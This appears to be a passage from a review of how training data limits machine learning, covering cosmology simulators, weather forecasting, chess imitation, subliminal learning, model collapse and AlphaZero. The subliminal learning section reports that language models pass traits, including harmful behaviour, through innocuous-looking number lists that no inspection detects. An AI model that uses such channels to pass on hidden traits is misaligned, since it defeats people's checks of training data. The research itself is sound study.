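All these codes use the same law of gravity, and their clustering statistics agree to within a few per cent. But Ramses calculates nearly empty regions in less detail than dense ones, so the empty regions look smoother. Gadget produces small clumps there, some of which may not be physical. Bayer and colleagues attribute the failure to such differences in resolution. The network also gave biased answers on Gadget's own output when they doubled the resolution, which supports this explanation. A network can therefore pick up numerical details that the programmer would not regard as claims about the universe.

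A November 2026 experiment had better results on a different task. In *Scaling and Cross-Simulation Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for Cosmic-Web Classification*, Thakkar and Shah (2026) trained networks to identify whether a galaxy lies in a void, a sheet, a filament or a dense knot of dark matter, using only the arrangement of the galaxies. They trained on IllustrisTNG, SIMBA or ASTRID and tested every combination on 100 new runs per model.

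The main score averages accuracy over the four categories, with 1 being perfect. The best type of network scored between 0.646 and 0.680 on new runs of the simulator it was trained on. Its lowest score on a different simulator was 0.621. A network trained on SIMBA scored slightly higher on IllustrisTNG than one trained on IllustrisTNG itself. These differences are small compared with the advantage of about 0.17 that the best networks had over one that classified each galaxy without using information from its neighbours.

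The number of galaxies still mattered, and some scores fell to about 0.2 in runs with fewer than about a hundred. The method may transfer well partly because it links neighbouring galaxies however far apart they are, so the links adapt to how crowded a region is. Nagamine and colleagues point out that IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and ASTRID have structurally similar feedback formulas, tuned to similar observations. This made the test easier, so success across those three is weaker evidence that the method would work on an independent code such as CROCODILE.

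### Ways to reduce dependence on one simulator

Modellers can widen the range of simulated universes, much as robotics researchers do with domain randomization, but varying more settings is not enough by itself. De Santi and colleagues also trained a network on IllustrisTNG runs that varied 28 settings, and it did not predict well on the other simulators. The variety of the resulting galaxies may matter more than the number of settings.

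Another option is to train the network on several simulation codes, so that it cannot rely on one code's formulas. Nagamine and colleagues plan to train on CROCODILE and IllustrisTNG together. For clumps of matter of a given size, the efficiency of star formation varies by a factor of 23 across the main range of CROCODILE runs, a range that includes IllustrisTNG's standard behaviour. Joint training should therefore require less extrapolation, though it cannot protect against an error that all the codes share.

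Researchers can also remove information that differs between simulation codes. When Bayer and colleagues blurred their maps over roughly 3 million light-years, the bias on Ramses and on high-resolution Gadget disappeared. The range of uncertainty widened, because blurring also removes real information.

They also tested a statistical method for detecting unfamiliar data before relying on a network's answer. The method gives a score of about 49 when two sets of maps come from the same source. Ramses and IllustrisTNG scored about 77 against Gadget. The three codes on which the network had worked well scored about 64, so the method gives a useful warning but can reject data the network would handle correctly.

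Domain adaptation trains a network on labelled simulations together with unlabelled observations from the setting where it will be used, and rewards it for using features that both have in common. *The Importance of Being Adaptable* (2025), which applies the method to clusters of galaxies, lists earlier uses in classifying galaxy shapes and studying gravitational lenses. Thakkar and Shah cite work in which it improved transfer between IllustrisTNG and SIMBA. However, a shared feature may not mean the same thing in both settings. If the same number of galaxies goes with a different matter density in the real universe than in the simulations, matching the features will not correct the network's estimate of that density.

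### Weather forecasting from reanalysis or direct observations

Cosmologists still need simulations because no survey provides the true matter density. Weather forecasters have more choice because later measurements show whether a forecast was right. They can train networks on a physics model's reconstruction of past weather or on the measurements themselves.

Most AI weather models learn from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather on a regular grid. Reanalysis starts with a short forecast from a physics model. Software adjusts the forecast to fit scattered measurements from weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites, and the next forecast starts from the adjusted state. Where measurements are sparse, the physics model fills the gaps. *Learning from nature* (2025) notes that networks trained on reanalysis learn the relationships the physics model used to fill them.

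Training on reanalysis data works very well for many purposes. *GraphCast* (2022) describes a network trained on ERA5, the most widely used reanalysis, that beat the most accurate physics-based systems of its kind on 90% of 1,380 test measures. A network can therefore outperform the type of physics model that helped make its training data. Measurements keep correcting the reanalysis, so the network learns from how the real atmosphere changed as well as from the physics model.

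The physics model's errors remain where the corrections are weak. Weather models also need subgrid formulas, and their simulated rain depends heavily on them. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026) reports that tropical rain occurs about twice as often in ERA5 as in several satellite products, and at the wrong time of day. ERA5 also underestimates rain from large tropical storm systems by 25–34%. The paper also describes a network trained on satellite measurements of rain instead, to bring its mix of light and heavy rain closer to those measurements.

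Similarly, *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) finds that ERA5 does not capture the full recorded strength of tropical cyclones, so networks trained to imitate it cannot directly produce correct intensities. ECMWF, the European weather centre that produces ERA5, has asked whether systems trained on reanalysis data will eventually reach a limit set by that data.

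The centre's alternative, GraphDOP, learns only from observations. *GraphDOP* (2024) reports useful forecasts up to five days ahead. Its forecasts of temperature near the ground were competitive with those of the centre's physics model, and at five days in the tropics they were closer to the measurements.

A regional system called ObsCast went further in 2026. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, trained it without any output from a physics model:

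1. They hid the reading at a weather station and trained a network to predict it from nearby stations, satellite images and, for rain, radar.
2. They applied this network everywhere on a grid, which gave complete hourly maps of past weather.
3. They trained a second network to forecast these maps up to 18 hours ahead from the preceding six hours of observations.

The maps serve the same purpose as a reanalysis, but a learned network, rather than a physics model, fills the gaps. Zhao and colleagues tested them at about 800 US stations they had kept out of training. Compared with the US weather service's hourly maps, the maps' errors were 5.9% lower for temperature, 17.5% lower for wind speed and 31.5% lower for humidity.

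They then compared the forecasts with three physics-based systems in regular use. At US stations, ObsCast had lower errors for most quantities and forecast times up to 18 hours ahead. For temperature, the leading US regional system did slightly better beyond 14 hours. ObsCast's rain forecasts were clearly better for the first four to eight hours, then the gap narrowed. The same method gave similar results in Europe, although the European centre's model predicted station temperatures slightly better in the last few hours of the forecast.

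Part of the wind result comes from a known bias in the US regional system, whose wind speeds tend to be higher than stations record. ObsCast did not learn that bias because it never trained on the system's output. The test may also favour ObsCast somewhat, because ObsCast learned from station readings, while physics models forecast averages over grid cells.

ObsCast covers only conditions near the ground, over land, in regions with many instruments. Its errors grew along the US–Canadian border, where it had little information about weather arriving from outside. Zhao and colleagues report that global systems trained only on observations still lag well behind physics-based ones and usually have a much coarser resolution, around 100 km.

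Several systems therefore combine the two sources. *Huracan* (2025) describes a global system that needs only observations to start a forecast and is about as accurate as ECMWF's leading physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. *HealDA* (2026) also starts from observations, but its network learns to reproduce ERA5, so training still treats the reanalysis as correct. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) trains its network on both reanalysis and raw observations. The reanalysis keeps the network's output physically consistent, and the observations correct errors in the reanalysis.

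## Experiments with human examples and model-written data

Nobody writes down the assumptions in a chess player's games or a language model's text. Experiments show that a model trained to copy such data can outperform its source and can learn patterns the source's makers didn't know were there. The confinement claim, applied to these sources, would rule out both. The average of several makers' data can be better than what any one of them could produce. Data can also contain less than its makers know.

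### Chess models that outplay their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on human games from the chess website Lichess. Each game was a line of text listing the moves, and the network learned to predict the next character. It was not given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The training games came only from players rated up to 1000 for one network, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the available points.

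The networks then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a standard chess program. The networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The one trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than those players. These ratings come from games against Stockfish, not against the players in the training data.

The improvement appeared only at low temperatures. Temperature controls how a model chooses among possible outputs. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each output with its predicted probability. At any other temperature T, it first raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. As T approaches zero, the model almost always picks the most probable output. The ratings of about 1500 came from a temperature of 0.001.

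### A majority vote among three players

Zhang and colleagues explain the result as a hidden majority vote. Suppose a network learns from three players, Ana, Ben and Cleo. They contribute equally, and each always plays the same way in a given position. The last two columns show how often the network finds the best move.

| Position | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Temperature 1 | Temperature near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
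| 1 | Error | Best move | Best move | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | Best move | Error | Best move | 67% | 100% |
| 3 | Best move | Best move | Error | 67% | 100% |
| 4 | Error | Same error | Best move | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | Error | Same error | Same error | 0% | 0% |

In the first three positions, each player finds the best move two times out of three. At a temperature of 1, the network does too, because it reproduces the average of the three players. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an average can never beat the best player in it. At a temperature of 0.5, the network finds the best move four times out of five. At a temperature near zero, it finds the best move every time and outplays all three players.

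Voting does harm in position 4, where two players make the same error, so lowering the temperature removes the one-in-three chance of the right move. In position 5, the best move never appears in the data, so no temperature can produce it. Over all five positions, the low-temperature network gets three right, which is no better than Cleo alone. AlphaZero avoided this limit by learning from games against itself.

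The real games fit this account. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per move, but by more than five in some positions, as one would expect if the network mostly avoided occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues also found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated one in more than random mistakes. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because they compared only three rating limits.

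So a model trained by imitation can do better than its teachers. But every move in the vote came from a person's game, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

### Other ways past the teachers

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for routes to transcendence that do not depend on voting. They built a large set of facts about fictional people and places, so no model could already know them. Simulated experts, each with some correct and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about these people and places, and the researchers trained a small language model on the paragraphs.

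They first confirmed that voting works in this setting. When each of 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' false beliefs were random, so wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities and the right answer was usually the most common, even without a majority.

People often share misconceptions, and a vote then fails. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues gave each expert specialities and made them more likely to write about those. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. They prove that with two experts, the model can beat both only if, on average, the expert who is better on a question is also more likely to write about it.

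The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. A question might ask for the capital of the country where a person was born, when one expert knew the country and another knew its capital. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies based on which words occur together. Varied phrasing in the training text raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%.

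In this case the model produced facts that none of its sources held, though those facts followed from what the sources held between them. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Model-written data can also transmit things that nobody can see in it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, under the name subliminal learning, and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

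1. Give a language model a hidden instruction saying that it loves cats. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

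*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Before training, the model chose cats in 3.1% of 2,000 answers. After training on numbers from the teacher instructed to love cats, it chose them in 91.1%. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher without that instruction chose them in 2.9%, so training on numbers does not by itself create the preference.

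Cloud and colleagues found the same kind of transfer through computer code and written-out reasoning, and for harmful behaviour as well as harmless preferences. They also looked for the trait in the data, using methods that included asking other language models to judge the outputs. None of these methods could identify it, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026).

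The signal seems to lie largely in accidental quirks that teacher and student share, rather than in faint associations, such as a cat-loving model writing more nines because cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to a model's parameters and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should have weakened the signal if it depended on meaningful associations, but the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in one model and 1.3 times as large in another. Shuffling the numbers within each answer, however, destroys the effect.

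### Why teacher and student need the same starting point

Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer when teacher and student came from different base models. A test with handwritten digits shows the reason more clearly. Li, Ying and colleagues gave a small network one output for each of the ten digits and some extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using only the digit outputs. The student then trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of pure noise.

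| Student | Accuracy on real digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting parameters as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different starting parameters | 9.5% |
| No training | 8.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The student that shared the teacher's starting point had learned to recognize digits without training on any pictures of them.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that accounts for this. Suppose teacher and student start from the same parameters, and training then moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount d. For any input, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into the resulting change in outputs. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

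s = η JᵀJd

The product of this step with the teacher's own movement is

d · s = η ‖Jd‖²

A square is never negative, so the student's step never goes against the teacher's, whatever the input. If the teacher took one small training step on digits, the student's step also lowers the error on digits, or at worst leaves it unchanged to a first approximation. If the student and teacher start with different parameters, their outputs also differ for reasons unrelated to the teacher's training, and this guarantee no longer holds.

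The theorem covers one small step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee the same direction over a long training run. Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured the direction over multiple steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using a digit test with three meaningless outputs. The student's steps pointed towards better digit recognition 78% of the time, though only very slightly, and these small effects added up to an average accuracy of 55.3%. When the researchers removed the part of each step that pointed towards better recognition, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well as before.

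*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect in language models to a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activity. The instruction to love cats acts much like such a vector, and the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher writes. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all the effect disappeared. Other models represent concepts differently, which would explain why the preference does not transfer to them.

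### How robust the effect is

Subliminal learning in language models is fragile. Most experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that the effect peaks when the add-on is of intermediate size and disappears when they train all the parameters. The effect also depends on the wording around the question. One student model chose wolves 50% of the time when the evaluation began with the same standard introduction as its training data, and 13% of the time without it, compared with 9% before training. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, although Hadley and Gultepe, using different settings, saw preferences close to 100% in the same model. LoRA cannot fully explain subliminal learning, because the digit networks did not use it.

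The student may also acquire something other than the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested 30 traits at a time and found that in 75% of cases, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that a test with an owl-loving teacher cannot show whether the student acquires the teacher's love of owls or only the idea of owls.

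*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass to a student through the scores a judge model gives the student's answers, even when the student trains only on those answers and not on data from the teacher.

In these experiments the researchers planted the trait, so they knew what to look for. Someone using a teacher with an unknown trait could read every line of the training data and find no sign of it. The experiments are strong evidence that data can transmit more than their makers understand. They are weaker evidence that models can discover patterns people have not named, because the data pass on information about the teacher. The student in the digit test learned something true about the world only because its teacher had trained on real digits.

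### Training repeatedly on a model's own output

Information can also disappear when each model trains on the output of the one before, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) report in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In what they call model collapse, rare cases vanish first, and later the output can narrow until it hardly resembles the original data.

Sampling alone can eliminate rare cases. Suppose each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, and each dataset has 1,000 items. A case that makes up one in 1,000 of the original data has a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample. If it is absent, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it never returns. The chance that it has disappeared rises to 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. A case that makes up a tenth of the original data is almost certain to survive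 ten rounds.

Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but they also added errors of their own, including some text that the first model would never have produced. Performance declined, but only slightly when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round.

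Low temperature speeds up the loss of unusual cases because it removes them from the generated text, which then becomes the next training set (Xie and Hu, 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*). The low temperature that made the chess networks stronger would therefore make their games a poorer record of how people play.

### Keeping real data

Many predictions of model collapse assume that each new generation of models is trained without any of the earlier data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) object in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that the data on the internet remain available after a model is trained. The outcome is very different if synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data.

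A simple case is estimating an average from n measurements with a known spread. Each generation draws n new values around the latest estimate. If these replace the old data, every round adds the same amount of random error, and after 100 rounds the variance of the estimate is 100 times its original value. If the new values join the old ones, each round has less influence than the one before, and the variance grows by a factor of

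1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The error stays bounded even though the real data become a vanishing share of the total. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Entity Ranking under Iterative Synthetic Data Augmentation* (2026) describes the same conclusion from earlier research on retraining.

Other results sound less reassuring. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "collapse". Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows without limit. When one image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, one team called it collapse and another did not. A small amount of synthetic data could cancel the benefit of a larger dataset without making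 errors keep growing.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic failure is unlikely under current practice, but they expect models to lose some rare cases, and they say it is unclear how many or how fast. This loss could make it harder for models to reveal patterns people have not named, since those patterns may well depend on rare cases.

### Checking outputs, and an exception

Developers can also check synthetic data, for example by running generated code, and discard bad examples before training. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset worked much better than unchecked data, and in some settings better than the full human-written dataset. However, checking cannot restore rare cases that the generator no longer produces.

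Training a model on its own unchecked output is not always harmful, at least in a single round. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model write about five million tokens without a prompt, then trained it gently on that text. The model improved at reasoning, mathematics and code, although one of the gains in mathematics soon faded. Training on the same amount of ordinary public text did not produce these gains.

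The results depended on which model wrote the text, a pattern that resembles subliminal learning. Text from a larger model of the same generation helped the small Qwen model more than text from a newer, more capable Qwen model with different training. Text from a Llama model often hurt performance. A Llama model trained on its own output did not improve at mathematics or code. Alemohammad and colleagues infer that this kind of training strengthens abilities a model already has and does not add new ones.

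In experiments with Pythia, another family of models, training on self-generated text also reduced word-for-word recall of memorised passages by more than 95%, while general performance held steady or improved.

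## Self-play and proof checking: data made under exact rules

When a language model trains on its own text, nothing in the text marks which parts are wrong. Board games and formal mathematics avoid this problem because a program can decide exactly who won a game or whether a proof is valid. A network can produce its own examples and get correct feedback on them without a human teacher.

### How AlphaZero makes its training data

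AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it generalises the method of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains that method in detail.

The program combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each possible move. It also outputs a value v, which estimates the result from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win).

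The search improves on the network's first choice by looking ahead. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that position. At every step along the way, the simulation takes the move with the highest total

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has found so far after that move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of earlier simulations that took it. The search therefore starts with moves to which the network gives a high probability and shifts towards moves with a high average value.

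Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the second move leads to better positions, the simulations might divide 400, 1,100 and 100. Those counts give new probabilities, written π, of about 25%, 69% and 6%. The network then trains to output the new probabilities at once, without the search. The full loop is:

1. Start with random parameters.
2. Play games in which the search chooses the moves for both sides.
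3. Score each finished game by the rules, and record the result z as 1 or −1 for the player to move in each position.
4. Adjust the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
5. Use the improved network in the search, and play more games.

Step 4 reduces the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The third discourages large parameters θ, and c sets the strength of that penalty.

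The designers supply the rules, the form of the network, the search and the loss, but no examples of good play. All the evidence about which moves win comes from applying the rules.

### Results with and without human games

DeepMind first trained one of the original AlphaGo's networks to predict human experts' moves, then refined it through self-play. It trained another network to predict the winner. One version, AlphaGo Fan, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. Another, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

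AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so this result does not isolate the effect of the training data. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same games, each of two design changes added about 600 rating points.

Two other comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of human data. The researchers trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was beating it at Go within 24 hours of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had the same basic algorithm and design but also used human games and hand-made features.

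| Program | Human games in training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

Without search during play, the same network rates slightly below AlphaGo Fan (last row). The full program's superhuman play is therefore not enough to show that the network contains superhuman patterns.

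Better evidence comes from joseki, the standard sequences of moves that professionals play in the corners of the board. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of these during training. At one stage it most often played a common professional sequence, but Silver and colleagues report that it eventually preferred variations that were previously unknown. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

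This is a counterexample to the strict form of the confinement claim. The designers knew every rule they gave the program, but they could not have written down corner sequences that professionals had never described. These sequences follow from the rules, so the generator did not omit them.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for familiar chess ideas inside the network. They used linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network can predict a known quantity. Some of the quantities came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. The researchers programmed another 116, including whether a player still has both bishops and whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

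The researchers fitted a separate probe for each concept, each layer and each stage of training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. Many concepts were hard to predict until about 32,000 of the million training steps, and then accuracy rose quickly. They also estimated how much each piece counted in the network's evaluations. After 128,000 steps, these values were close to those people commonly use.

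AlphaZero trained on no human games, so it must have reached these ideas because they help to win under the rules of chess. The probes' accuracy usually stopped rising about halfway through the network. But a probe can find only what someone has already defined, and it does not show that the network uses the information. An automatic method also picked out patterns in the network's activity, and most of those in the later layers remain unexplained.

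*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding in a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may hold unfamiliar concepts, or familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

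AlphaZero's choice of openings did not follow human history either. In the earliest recorded games, people nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and adopted other first moves over the centuries. AlphaZero began with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely and then narrowed its choice. Separate training runs could also reach different conclusions under the same rules. In one well-known opening, Black has two replies that experts consider about equally good. One run gave the first reply a probability of 92.8%, and another gave it 5.5%.

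### The search for chess concepts missing from human games

McGrath and colleagues started from human concepts, so their method could not find a concept that people had not already named. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues started from AlphaZero's choices instead. Their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), is the journal version of their 2023 preprint.

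They selected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. These positions were likely to depend on something the program had learned late. For each one, they took the line of play that the search preferred and some lines that it rejected. Let z⁺ be the network's internal activity at a step in the preferred line, and z⁻ its activity at the same step in a rejected line. Both are long lists of numbers. The researchers then looked for a list of weights v, the concept vector, that

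minimises Σ|vᵢ| such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step

The dot product v·z multiplies each number in z by its weight and adds up the results. Under the inequality, the preferred line must score at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. Minimising the sum of the weights' sizes makes the vector sparse, with most weights at zero, so it depends on only a small part of the network's activity. For plans that prevent something from happening, the researchers reversed the inequality.

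Many vectors found this way fit only one position or describe something people already know. Schut and colleagues filtered them with two tests.

The teachability test checks whether a vector captures something that applies to other positions. The researchers collected more positions in which the same vector separated good lines from bad ones. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in less than 20% of these positions, a requirement that removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors. They trained this version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Copies trained instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved less.

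The novelty test uses spectral analysis, which finds the main directions in which a set of lists of numbers varies. The researchers recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and did the same for grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. They then approximated each concept vector using the main directions of each set, with the same number of directions from both. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

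A concept can pass this test without being new to people, because the test compares games and does not check books or players' knowledge. An idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use might therefore look novel. The comparison also depends on how AlphaZero's own network represents the human games.

In one of the positions, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn move by Black, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This exposed Black's king just enough that, several moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but this combination was unfamiliar. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious what the positions belonging to one concept have in common.

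### The study with four grandmasters

To test whether people could learn the concepts, the researchers worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test. The players first attempted one set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions without any names or explanations for the concepts, and then attempted a new set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

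| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The journal's table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but 7 of 16 matches both the stated gain of 6 percentage points and the 44% in the preprint by Schut and colleagues. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers to 24. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

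The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With eight rises, three ties and two falls, that average implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is more than twice that minimum, so chance alone is still not a very likely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned puzzles to the first or second test, which guards against a consistent difference in difficulty, but the players may have improved with practice. They accept that the training might simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think players this strong are less susceptible to that. A control group could have studied random AlphaZero positions, as the comparison network did in the teachability test.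 Without one, the study gives good evidence that grandmasters can learn to predict AlphaZero's moves better, but weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts.

The method also assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, so that a weighted sum can detect it. If AlphaZero represents some ideas in a more complicated way, the search will have missed them. That would make the list of concepts incomplete but would not undermine the ones that passed the tests. A vector might also mix several ideas, which could explain why some concepts are hard to describe.

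### Changes in professional Go

Professional Go games are a much larger but uncontrolled record of what people may have learned from self-play programs. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, analysed tournament games from 1980 to 2026. They measured "strategic tension", which is high when many unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. To estimate the tension in each position, they placed a stone at random and used KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, to calculate how the predicted ownership of different areas changed together. They repeated this many times.

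Tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before the rise. Games since 2016 are closer to those of Leela Zero, a self-taught program, than earlier games were. Simple habits do not explain the rise. Some programs play farther from the previous move, but modern professionals play slightly closer to it than their predecessors did.

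The timing suggests that professionals adopted some of the programs' approach, but the rise began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues note that it coincided with earlier Go programs based on tree search. The trend alone is not enough to separate the influence of these programs from that of other changes in training and competition.

### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

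Exact rules guarantee the right result for every game a program plays in training, but the program may still miss some kinds of game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, exploited such gaps in training to beat KataGo, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does.

Researchers trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker could only make legal moves, but during training and play it could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. It learned to play moves that led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones. In Go, a player captures connected stones by filling the last empty point next to them. KataGo did not respond to the threat to the ring until it was too late.

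The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. But the attacker was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. Human experts could learn its strategy and beat several leading programs without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences for KataGo. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, starting a small share of its self-play games from hand-written ring positions. For the second, the researchers alternated between training a new attacker and training KataGo against it for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

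| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | Tricking KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring, with many attacking stones exposed | 512 | 81% |
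| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker, and the attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the defended program examined 4,096 positions per move. But each defence worked much better against known attacks than new ones. People see little difference between the rings and find them all about equally easy to defend against.

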